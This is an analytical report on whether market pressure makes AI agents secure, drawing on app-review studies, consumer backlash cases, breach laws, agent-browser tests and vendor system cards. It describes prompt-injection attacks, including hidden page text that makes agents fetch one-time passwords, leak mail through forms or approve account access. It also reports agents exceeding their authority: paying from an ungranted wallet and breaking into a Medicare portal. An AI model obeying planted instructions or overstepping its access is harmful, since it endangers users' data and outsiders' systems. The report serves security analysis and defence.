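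Even if a reliable rating showed them how secure an agent was, buyers might not pay to prevent harm to other people. Blythe and colleagues asked people only about incidents that would affect them personally, so their experiment did not measure what buyers would pay to protect anyone else.

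## Customer backlash after security failures

Customers who can't judge an agent's security before they buy it may still react when it fails. Customer backlash means the complaints, bad reviews, cancellations and lost sales that follow once a security failure becomes known. Responding to news of a failure is easier for buyers than comparing products. A vendor that fears backlash has a reason to spend on security before anything goes wrong.

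Backlash makes a product more secure only if somebody discovers the failure and makes it public, customers blame the firm that could have prevented it, and they can hurt that firm by moving to a rival or in some other way, such as leaving a one-star review. The firm then has to repair the underlying weakness, not just issue a reassuring statement. If discovery, correct blame and a way to hurt the firm were each present in 70% of cases, independently of one another, only about a third of failures would expose the vendor to backlash (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

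### What app reviews changed

Felt and colleagues suggested that a few expert Android users might protect everyone else by complaining in app reviews. The best direct test is *Short Text, Large Effect*, by Nguyen, Derr and colleagues. In 2017 they collected 62,838 versions of 2,583 of the most downloaded Android apps, along with 4.5 million reviews in English. They labelled 3,891 reviews by hand and used them to train a program to recognise reviews about security or privacy. The program found 5,527 such reviews, or about one in 820. These reviews are rare in other samples too. In *An Empirical Study on User Reviews Targeting Mobile Apps' Security & Privacy*, Mukherjee, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020) put them at 0.5% of about 2.2 million reviews.

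The researchers then compared each app's code before and after the review. They counted an update as privacy-related if it removed a permission or removed code that used a protected resource, such as location. They found such an update after 3,359 of the 5,527 reviews (60.77%), and in about three quarters of those cases it was the next version.

That percentage probably overstates the effect of reviews, because popular apps change their permissions often. The researchers found 5,994 privacy-related updates, and only 1,488 of them, about a quarter, followed a security or privacy review. They also matched reviews to updates loosely. They linked 3,359 reviews to an update but could identify the permission mentioned in only 2,898 reviews. For at least 461 of the matched reviews, then, nobody could have checked that the developer had removed the permission the user was complaining about.

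To see whether complaints predicted improvements, Nguyen and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to an outcome when the others stay the same. They used 15,835 updates, of which 3,295, or 21%, were privacy-related. In simplified form, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = the app's own baseline + 2.568 × s + other factors

where p is the probability that an update is privacy-related and s is the share of recent reviews that concern security or privacy. The other factors are the average star rating, how often the developer replies to reviews, the app's category, and whether it asks for permissions during use. Each app has its own baseline because some developers improve privacy more often than others, whatever their users write.

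The paper reports an odds ratio of 13.04 (e^2.568) for these reviews, which describes a jump from no reviews about security or privacy to only such reviews. The real shares averaged between 0.1% and 0.25%. Even if the share rose by ten percentage points, the odds of an update being privacy-related would rise by a factor of only about 1.29 (e^0.2568). An update with a 21% chance of being privacy-related would then have a chance of about 25%. The relationship is statistically clear, but modest for any plausible number of complaints.

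The regression doesn't prove that complaints caused even this modest change. An app that starts asking for too much attracts complaints and also has more to remove. The separate baselines account for lasting differences between apps, but not for a new advertising library that annoys users and the developer was about to drop anyway. Google was also tightening its privacy rules at the time. The quick response is weak evidence because leading apps often release a new version every few weeks, and the developer may already have been working on the change.

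Developers' replies are more convincing evidence. In 96 of them, the developer confirmed the problem and said that a fix was out or on its way. The researchers found a privacy-related change in the next version in 78 of those cases. The backlash very probably prompted those changes, but 78 is only 1.4% of the reviews. Another 397 replies explained why the app needed the permission.

Users can complain only about what they notice. Apps that asked for permissions during use received more security and privacy reviews than apps that listed them at installation. The paper reporting this describes the difference as "1.46 times more", and its averages of 0.25% and 0.1% of all reviews imply about two and a half times as many. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because prompts during use were introduced later and *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (Akgul, Mazurek and Seguin, 2024)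 found that privacy-related reviews grew consistently over ten years.

Android users used to object when a calculator or torch app asked for internet access. Nguyen and colleagues counted 228 such reviews of apps with the old installation screen, which showed the request. Android 6 began granting internet access automatically, without showing it to users by default, and the researchers found 38 complaints about apps built for that version or later. These are counts, not rates, but the most likely explanation is that people complained less because they no longer saw the request. Users are even less likely to notice that an AI agent is easy to hijack.

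The study also shows how hard it can be to blame the right firm. The researchers traced 422 cases to particular code. In 206, the code using the protected resource came entirely from outside suppliers, often advertising companies, and in 72 it came entirely from the app developer. Complaining to the developer could still work, because the developer could remove the outside code. An agent may also combine one company's model with other companies' tools, and a user whose card number leaks might reasonably suspect the shop or the bank before any of the companies behind the agent.

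### Zoom, Ring and Recall

Three cases show the order in which customers, officials and companies acted. Zoom, the video-meeting service, grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as Covid-19 closed offices and schools. Strangers began joining meetings uninvited to shout abuse or show pornography. On 30 March the FBI warned about these intrusions, and New York's attorney general wrote to Zoom to ask about its security. The next day The Intercept reported that Zoom's meetings didn't have the end-to-end encryption it advertised, which would have kept even Zoom from decoding them.

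On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, promised to stop developing new features for 90 days and put all the company's engineers to work on trust, safety and privacy, a plan that resembled Microsoft's 2002 security drive. Within days Zoom had turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Zoom in November, after the company had started to introduce real end-to-end encryption. The settlement therefore can't have prompted the earlier fixes, although the prospect of one might have. Customers and officials had both put pressure on Zoom in the week of Yuan's promise. SpaceX had already banned its staff from using Zoom, and New York City's schools began to abandon it a few days later.

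A dispute that June is better evidence that backlash can change what a company does. Yuan said free users wouldn't get end-to-end encryption, partly so Zoom could work with law enforcement. Users and civil liberties groups objected, and about two weeks later Zoom agreed to offer it to free users who verified their accounts. Zoom changed the specific policy people had objected to, and regulators weren't publicly demanding the change.

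Zoom's growth to 300 million daily participants in April 2020 doesn't show that its customers were indifferent to security, because the pandemic was increasing demand for every video-calling service and people invited to a meeting have to use whatever the host has chosen. The FTC alleged that Zoom had been making misleading claims about its encryption since at least 2016. For much of that time, customers couldn't have punished Zoom for weak encryption because they didn't know about it.

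In December 2019 a man broke into a Mississippi family's account with Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, and spoke to their eight-year-old daughter through the camera in her bedroom. Similar reports followed from other states. Ring said that nobody had breached its systems and that the intruders were using passwords stolen from other services. This put much of the blame on customers, although Ring could have required a second proof of identity at login. It began requiring one in February 2020.

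Public anger is a much more likely cause of Ring's new login rule than the FTC's order, because the FTC didn't announce its case against Ring until May 2023. But Ring was also under pressure from five senators, who had written to Amazon about Ring's security in November 2019, and from customers who had filed claims for compensation. Google announced a similar login requirement for its Nest cameras a week before Ring did. Nest had also suffered break-ins, so Google's decision doesn't show what a camera company would have done without them.

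The FTC's case also covered problems that customers were unlikely to discover. It alleged that intruders had compromised the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, far more than had made the news, and that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Customers may not notice an intruder who watches without speaking through the camera. The order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and to set up a privacy and security programme.

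Microsoft's Recall drew a backlash before its release. Microsoft announced the feature for new Windows laptops on 20 May 2024. Recall would take frequent pictures of the screen so that users could search for anything they had seen. Britain's data protection regulator said within days that it was making enquiries. Security researchers then showed that malware on the computer could read Recall's database, which stored the text of those pictures unencrypted, and one of them published a tool that extracted the data. On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that it would add encryption and require a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. On 13 June it withdrew Recall from the laptops' launch, which was planned for 18 June.

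Microsoft had strong reasons to listen besides the fear of losing laptop sales. A US government review board had criticised its security culture that spring, and Microsoft's president was testifying to Congress on the day the company announced the delay. General worry about its reputation could have led Microsoft to improve almost anything, but the changes closely addressed the researchers' objections, which suggests that their criticism was a cause.

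Microsoft changed Recall's design as well as its settings. It moved Recall's data into a protected part of the computer, let users remove the feature, and held back general release until April 2025. It also added a filter to avoid saving sensitive information, but a Tom's Hardware reviewer found in December 2024 that Recall still captured some credit card numbers. Researchers could check the new design because Recall ran on computers they owned. Outsiders would find it harder to check a fix to an agent that runs on its vendor's servers.

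### What firms lose after a breach

Famous cases may mislead, because people remember a failure partly for the reaction it caused. Economists have studied larger samples with event studies, which compare a firm's share price after some news with the price expected from movements in the wider market. In 2003, Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found that share prices dropped significantly after breaches that exposed confidential information, but not after other security breaches. In 2006, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that share prices fell by about 0.6% on the day a privacy breach was announced, but that the effect soon faded.

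A 2007 study by Telang and Wattal is closer to the case of agents, because it concerns companies that sell insecure software. They examined 147 announcements of software flaws and found that the vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average. The fall was larger when the vendor had no patch ready and in more competitive markets. The effect of competition fits the idea that backlash depends on customers having another vendor to switch to.

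A 0.6% fall costs shareholders of a $100 billion company $600 million, enough to pay for many safeguards. But managers have much less reason to act on a loss that disappears within days than on a permanent one. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about compensation, fines and repair costs as well as lost customers, so event studies can't isolate the effect of customer backlash.

RAND, an American research institute, surveyed about 2,000 adults and published the results in 2016. Roughly a quarter remembered being told in the previous year that their data had been breached. Only 11% of those affected said they had stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response. The 11% may be too high, given how much Android users overstated their record of rejecting apps.

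In the earlier invented example, the vendor would lose $1.92 million if every victim cancelled for a year, slightly less than the cost of the safeguard. If only 11% cancelled, it would lose about $211,000, and that figure assumes every victim finds out.

In a 2018 study, Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika used a retailer's sales records, rather than survey answers, to compare customers whose data had been exposed in a breach with those whose data had not. Spending fell among the affected customers, which is good evidence that the breach caused the fall. But customers also moved purchases from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels, and the most regular customers reacted least. A vendor that sells an agent alongside a chatbot, an email service and a phone may likewise keep much of its unhappy users' business.

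### Laws that make breaches known

In 2003, California became the first American state to require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and other states followed. These breach notification laws make security failures more likely to become known, and leave customers to decide how to respond.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti tested the effect of state data breach disclosure laws in a 2011 paper. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in reported identity theft between states that had just passed a law and states that hadn't. This comparison controls for national trends and lasting differences between states. Using data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had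 found no statistically significant effect.

The reduction may not have come from backlash. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, but the people who received the letters may also have cancelled cards and watched their bank accounts more closely. The study measured identity theft, not companies' security, so its results fit both explanations. Some thefts also go unreported, and a new law might encourage people to report them.

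A similar duty to report breaches might help with agents, but a company can report only what it detects. A database theft may leave a record of an unusual login, but the vendor of a hijacked agent may have no record that distinguishes a stolen bank statement from one the user wanted to send. Laws written for breaches of a company's own records also may not all apply when an agent leaks data from its user's mailbox.

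### How agent users have reacted

Users will leave an AI product over something they dislike. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, according to estimates published for the analytics firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews rose by 775%. Anthropic had refused such a deal, and downloads of its Claude app jumped. Within days, Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time.

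This backlash was over politics rather than a security failure, but it shows that users had alternatives and could act at once. The news was easy to understand, and nobody had to trace a loss back to its cause. The backlash was also smaller than it looks from the percentages. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday, but part of the drop may be an ordinary weekend dip, since Lee also reports that they were only 2% down on the previous week.

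Users of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on their own computers, have had many security failures to react to. Between 27 January and 1 February 2026, researchers found more than 230 malicious add-ons for it that posed as tools for tasks such as trading cryptocurrency, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that China's national cybersecurity response team also issued an alert about the agent.

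In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that described concrete security concerns. One user complained that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. They drew 543 pieces of protective advice from the replies, most commonly to limit what the agent can access. Other advice included running it on a separate machine and writing one's own add-ons instead of trusting the public store.

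These users were taking precautions themselves, which may reduce the harm without putting much pressure on OpenClaw's developers. They also had no subscription to cancel. Complaints in the project's public list of problems on the software site GitHub reached the developers more directly. The developers had closed 137 of the 180 concrete security reports that Akhond and colleagues examined. Closing a report doesn't prove that they fixed the flaw, but they did fix some. After one report that users couldn't easily check what the agent was about to do, the developers added a screen that shows pending actions and requires approval. Most buyers of a $20 subscription probably lack the technical knowledge to file such a report.

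A larger study, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts and found that repeated failures rarely led OpenClaw users to quit. Instead, they tried another model, moved the agent to another computer, or gave it easier tasks. But these were reliability failures, such as planning a job and never doing it, and people may react differently to a leak of their mail.

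Of the 44,767 posts that described a consequence of using OpenClaw, 1,026 (2.3%) were mainly about exposure to risk. Most of the security concerns were about the access users had granted rather than harm they had already suffered. Each post received only one outcome label, so the count leaves out posts that were mainly about quitting, even if security was the reason. Ma and colleagues also counted posts rather than people, and anyone who gives up on OpenClaw will probably stop posting about it. The study therefore shows that many users kept using OpenClaw after failures, but it can't show how many left over security.

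Some users may not react to a security failure because they don't notice it. According to *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to attacks involving agents, users tend to assume that an agent that performs well is also safe. Technically trained users made this mistake too. This makes backlash less likely against the most capable agents, which are also likely to have the most access.

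The flaws in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, became public because researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, looked for them. They hid instructions on a web page, using methods such as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it could follow those instructions and fetch a one-time password from the user's email, as *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes. Rivals have a commercial reason to look for such flaws, so they can catch some that ordinary users would miss.

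Brave says it told Perplexity privately about the flaw in Comet in July 2025, and that Perplexity made a first repair two days later. Brave published its findings on 20 August. Customer backlash can't have caused the first repair, because customers didn't yet know of the flaw, though Perplexity may have acted to avoid a backlash. That repair was incomplete, and Brave said after publication that a later one was too. Comet's total number of users would reveal little about how customers reacted, because Perplexity had mostly limited the browser to people on its most expensive plan, then made it free to everyone that October. A useful measure would track how many existing users left before and after the disclosure, and compare that with departures from similar browsers.

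### When the victim isn't a customer

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had done things nobody had authorised. It set up a public page for them after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and issued its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model that OpenAI was testing made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In another, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

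These cases differ from prompt injection because no attacker misled the agent. They offer only weak evidence about whether customers punish a vendor whose agents do harm, because the agents harmed outsiders during OpenAI's own training and testing. ChatGPT subscribers lost nothing and had no faulty product to return, though some might still have cancelled on principle, as many people apparently did over the military deal.

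ChatGPT's total audience can't show whether customers left over security failures. Its market share had already fallen below 50% by June 2026, before OpenAI set up its disclosure page, so the page can't explain the fall. Hale (2026) reported that month in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. Later growth wouldn't prove that existing customers didn't care, since new users could outnumber those who left. Daily app removals and cancellations around each announcement, compared with those of rival apps, would be better evidence.

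Forlini reports that OpenAI strengthened its security controls, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI described these changes as a response to the incidents, and made them without any measured loss of customers. The changes mostly protect outsiders from models in development, so they do little for a subscriber whose agent reads a malicious email.

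The breach of an Australian government website shows most clearly who reacted when the victim wasn't a customer. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it notified the agency that runs Medicare by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. This timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents released to parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients'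 records.

 

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, and Kobie (2026) described officials as furious about the delay. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the incident gave the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The government had ways to respond that an unhappy subscriber doesn't, but it too depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. The agency learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI had searched its own records. If companies that disclose breaches are met mainly with anger, a less forthcoming company may decide not to search its records.

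## Demands from business customers and what agent vendors do unprompted

Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI decided to report it. A large business customer can require such reports by writing a deadline for them into the contract before it buys. Its security specialists can also send the vendor a long questionnaire, ask for an independent auditor's report and test the product by attacking it before any staff use it. If they aren't satisfied, the company can withhold a contract worth far more than a consumer's subscription.

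A company that buys an agent for 10,000 employees at $20 each per month would pay the vendor $2.4 million a year. In the earlier invented example, the vendor turned down a $2 million safeguard because it would prevent only $400,000 in lost subscriptions. One customer of this size could reverse that decision by making the safeguard a condition of the sale.

Consumers also benefit from a safeguard for business customers if the vendor builds it into something both use. Training a model to resist planted text costs about the same however many people use it, and keeping a weaker model for consumers would only make extra work. But consumers are less likely to get an administrator who decides which sites the agent may open, or a contractual promise of compensation.

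Some vendors also charge extra for security. Microsoft used to reserve its most detailed email logs for customers on premium plans. In 2023 the US State Department, which paid for these logs, used them to discover that Chinese hackers were reading officials' mail. Victims on cheaper plans had little chance of detecting the intrusion. Microsoft agreed to give those customers more of the logs at no extra charge only after public criticism and pressure from the US government.

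### Disclosure policies at IoT makers

IoT devices allow a rough comparison between companies that sell to businesses and companies that sell to households. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), a report for the IoT Security Foundation, looked for vulnerability disclosure policies, which are published ways for researchers to report security flaws to a manufacturer. It found one at 44 of 48 makers of business devices (92%), compared with 199 of 491 makers of consumer devices (41%).

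Legal pressure can't easily explain the gap, because it has been stronger on makers of consumer devices. Britain has required them to provide a way to report flaws since April 2024, and at the time of the survey it was still asking for views on devices for businesses.

But the two groups contain different firms, and the researchers chose them differently. They found the consumer makers through retailers' bestseller lists and update that group every year. They have followed a selection of business makers since 2021 and added none in 2025. Only 16 of 68 newcomers to the consumer list had a policy in 2025, but excluding newcomers raises the consumer share to just 43%.

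Size may matter more than having business customers. Among consumer firms, 7 of 8 television makers and 13 of 16 makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment had a policy, which is close to the business rate. Many of these are large electronics companies with legal departments and a brand to protect, and some also sell to businesses. A better test would track whether consumer manufacturers that start selling to businesses adopt policies sooner than similar firms that don't.

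A policy shows that a researcher who finds a flaw has somewhere to report it, not that the product is secure. Still, consumers could benefit here from what businesses demand, since a company that sets up a reporting address for its office cameras can easily use it for its doorbells.

### Microsoft's 2002 security drive

The best-known case of business customers changing a software company's security is Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme. In July 2001 a self-spreading program called Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers running IIS, Microsoft's software for hosting websites. Another, Nimda, followed in September. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, then advised companies hit by both to look immediately for alternatives to IIS. Many large companies follow Gartner's advice, and one alternative, Apache, was free and already ran more websites than IIS.

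Microsoft responded in October with a programme to help businesses secure their servers. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all employees in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Within weeks the Windows division stopped developing features, trained about 8,500 people in secure programming and set them to look for flaws in existing code. Microsoft had planned for this to take a month, but it took about two and cost around $100 million.

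Windows Server 2003, the first server version to come out of this work, did not install IIS unless the customer asked for it. Microsoft's Steve Lipner and Michael Howard later counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a comparable period after release. The drop is large, although the count is Microsoft's own and a bulletin can cover several flaws.

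The threat of losing business customers was probably a major cause. The memo came four months after Gartner's advice, and Microsoft thoroughly rebuilt IIS, the product that customers were threatening to abandon. But Microsoft had other reasons to act. The attacks of 11 September had made governments more worried about infrastructure, and an American National Academies panel suggested that January that lawmakers consider making software companies liable for insecure products. A famous threat from the US Air Force came too late to have prompted the memo. Its chief information officer, John Gilligan, said publicly in March 2002 that it would take its business to whoever offered better security.

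Home users waited longer, though they gained from some of the same repairs because Windows XP shared much of its code with the server product. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the 2002 review had missed, and it hit home computers badly. A year later, 31 months after the memo, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on XP's firewall by default. Blaster is at least as likely to have prompted that update as anything business customers had said.

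In 2004 the Air Force combined its many Microsoft contracts into a deal worth about $500 million and had the company supply Windows with secure settings already in place. Those settings became the basis for a standard across the federal government, but consumers who bought a laptop in a shop still got the ordinary version.

### Whether businesses get safer agents

Gartner has since given similar advice about AI agents. Its analysts told companies in December 2025 to ban AI browsers because of the security risks, according to the technology news site ITPro. Later that month OpenAI announced the improvements it made to Atlas after its AI attacker's tests, along with a "rapid response loop" for finding and fixing further flaws. Gartner's warning probably didn't prompt this work, which would have taken more than a few weeks. A ban also doesn't tell the vendor how secure the product must be for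 the ban to be lifted.

Business customers get more control than consumers. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, individuals could download it freely, but employees of companies on the Enterprise plan could use it only if an administrator allowed it. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which blocks some of the ways a hijacked session could send data out. OpenAI offered it first to business, education and healthcare customers, and said consumers would get it later.

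Platforms that give business customers more control over their agents don't always have safer defaults. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Consumer agents typically came with protections built in, whereas platforms on which businesses build their own agents offered optional protections and left customers to set them up. Of the 13 business platforms, 7 described ways to add such protections but no means of isolating the agent from other systems.

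HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can let an agent run in the background without it. A new email or a database change can then set the agent off with nobody watching. This suits a company with a security team, but a small firm without one may end up worse protected than someone using a consumer product.

Businesses are advised to do much of the security work themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that their software check that the user is authorized to take each action an agent attempts, and that a person approve every payment and data export. A household can't add such checks to a finished product, so it depends on the ones the vendor chooses to include.

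### Tests of seven AI browsers

In the most informative outside comparison of these products, University of Washington researchers examined whether AI browsers preserve the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995. The policy stops one website from reading or changing another's content, even when both are open at once or one contains the other. For example, it prevents an ad on a webmail page from reading the mail around it.

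An agent can get around this rule without breaking it, because it reads the whole screen as the user does. Suppose the advertisement contains hidden text telling any agent that summarises the page to type its summary into a form inside the advertisement. When the user asks for a summary of their mail, the agent follows the hidden text and fills in the form. The form then automatically sends the summary to the attacker, even though the browser still blocks the advertisement from reading the mail itself.

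For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) built test websites and tried the same requests on seven products in January and February 2026. They checked whether each agent could read content embedded from another site, whether it would type into a page when the user asked, and whether it would do so when the page contained the instruction.

| Product | Reads content embedded from another site | Types into pages for the user | Obeyed the page in a simple test | Vendor's response |
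|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declined the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | Engaged |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Declined the report |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | Engaged |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | Engaged |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | None |

The researchers successfully used Atlas to steal data in both directions between a page and a frame embedded in it. The next three products in the table had the same combination of access and abilities, but their models refused the planted instructions. One replied that its security protocols didn't allow it to follow instructions embedded in web content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner weren't trying to devise clever injections, so a refusal shows only that the model resisted a crude one.

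In that simple test, the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which few real victims would do. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. That was accurate, but it didn't address the researchers' question, which was how much an attacker could reach once an injection had worked. OpenAI itself expects that some injections will always work.

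The tests also found problems that aren't in the table. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page, which would make a hijacked agent especially dangerous. Edge's agent couldn't act on pages, but it read the user's other open tabs without asking. Several agents mixed information from different sites in their memory, so an agent might take a false phone number from a fake bank page and present it weeks later as the bank's real one.

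Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts to the university, and its browser, Edge, was among the safer ones. This doesn't seem a strong reason to doubt the results, since the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat and the paper also criticises Edge.

According to a later University of Washington press release, the least risky product, Firefox AI Mode, was also the least capable. It received only the text of a page, and only when the user pressed a button. A company that wants to sell an agent for booking holidays can't copy that design. "Companies are pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure," Roesner said. The researchers recommended that people avoid AI browsers for now.

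Other investigators had similar trouble with vendors. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft through AI browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) but didn't name the products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, in which researcher and vendor agree on when to publish a flaw. In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack that hijacked five agents, including Edge's Copilot, when they visited a malicious page, and some of the vendors declined to patch it, according to Callahan in Forkast. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to make them look weak, but a vendor could check its demonstration.

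### The attack rates that vendors publish

A system card is an AI developer's description of a new model and its safety test results. Anthropic's cards include unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported results by type of product and number of attempts, and VentureBeat summarised the results for corporate security teams. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on.

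If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 0.79). The actual rate rose much more slowly, which means some tasks resisted almost every attack while others were compromised within a few tries. The success rate over repeated attempts matters more for consumers, because an attacker gets another try each time an agent reads a malicious page.

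Browser attacks have become much less successful since then, at least in Anthropic's tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 card, gives these success rates:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The rates depend heavily on the test. Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.29% in Anthropic's earlier test of browser attacks and 55.41% here because the attacks or safeguards were different. Comparisons within this table are fairer, and they show a very large improvement.

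Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Consumers got comparable protection about three months later with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reported that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous Opus model to 2.0% for Opus 5. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust yet on Gray Swan's test.

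Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level). If a popular agent encountered a million planted instructions a year, a 2% rate would mean 20,000 successful attacks. The scenarios also aren't a random sample, because criminals can read about the defences and look for attacks the testers didn't try.

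The vendors don't claim to have solved the problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that Anthropic still called the risk meaningful after reducing the attack success rate for its browser extension to about 1% in late 2025. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which falls short of claiming immunity.

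### What most vendors leave out

Anthropic is unusual. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in their index disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no public information on outside testing. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself rather than its underlying model. An agent-specific card matters because the model is only one part of an agent, and in the Washington tests, the surrounding browsers differed greatly in what they let the model see and do.

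Vendors were more willing to report what their agents could do than how safe they were. They published programming or computer-use test scores for nine of the agents, often without safety results. The researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Perplexity's Comet, one of the most autonomous agents in the index.

The index covers only what companies publish, so some of the 25 may have run tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and four companies sent substantive comments. Several vendors have published more since the index closed at the end of 2025.

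Business platforms disclosed less about safety than browser agents or chat products did, which suggests that business customers' demands do not lead to public disclosure. Information was missing for 66% of the safety items on business platforms, 60% on browser agents and 44% on chat products. Business platforms mostly offer certificates of compliance with general security standards. HubSpot reports that a testing firm tried to break into Breeze, but publishes neither the methods nor the results. A large customer may be able to see the report on such a test after signing a confidentiality agreement, in which case its bargaining power gets it information that consumers never see.

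Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are more common than published test results. Of the 30 agents, 18 (60%) had a bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy. That is a higher share than among consumer IoT makers, though the index favours large, well-known companies. Anthropic has used a live bug bounty as one of its tests for prompt injection, according to the contents of one of its system cards. But a reporting channel is useful only if the vendor accepts the reports, and OpenAI has long run a bounty programme but declined the Washington report.

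Approval steps also vary. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that asked for approval only at risky points such as logins and payments, and five agents with a mode for watching them during critical actions. Once started, Comet ran on its own.

An approval step gives no protection if the agent itself can approve the request. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tests this with tasks that only require reading. Text planted in a page leads the agent to a second site, where it grants access to an account that the user never mentioned. To the second site, this looks like an ordinary click by the account's owner. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers replayed the same action with broad access rights and with rights limited to the user's task. Whether the action went through depended on the access rights, regardless of what the model had chosen to do.

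Google has built defences of this sort into Chrome. Its *Chrome Security* post describes a separate model, the Critic, which can reject the agent's proposed actions, and "Origin Sets", which restrict the agent to sites relevant to its task. If the Critic keeps rejecting actions, the agent can hand control back to the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision. In their tests, Chrome's agent still read content embedded from another site.

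### Is competition making agents secure?

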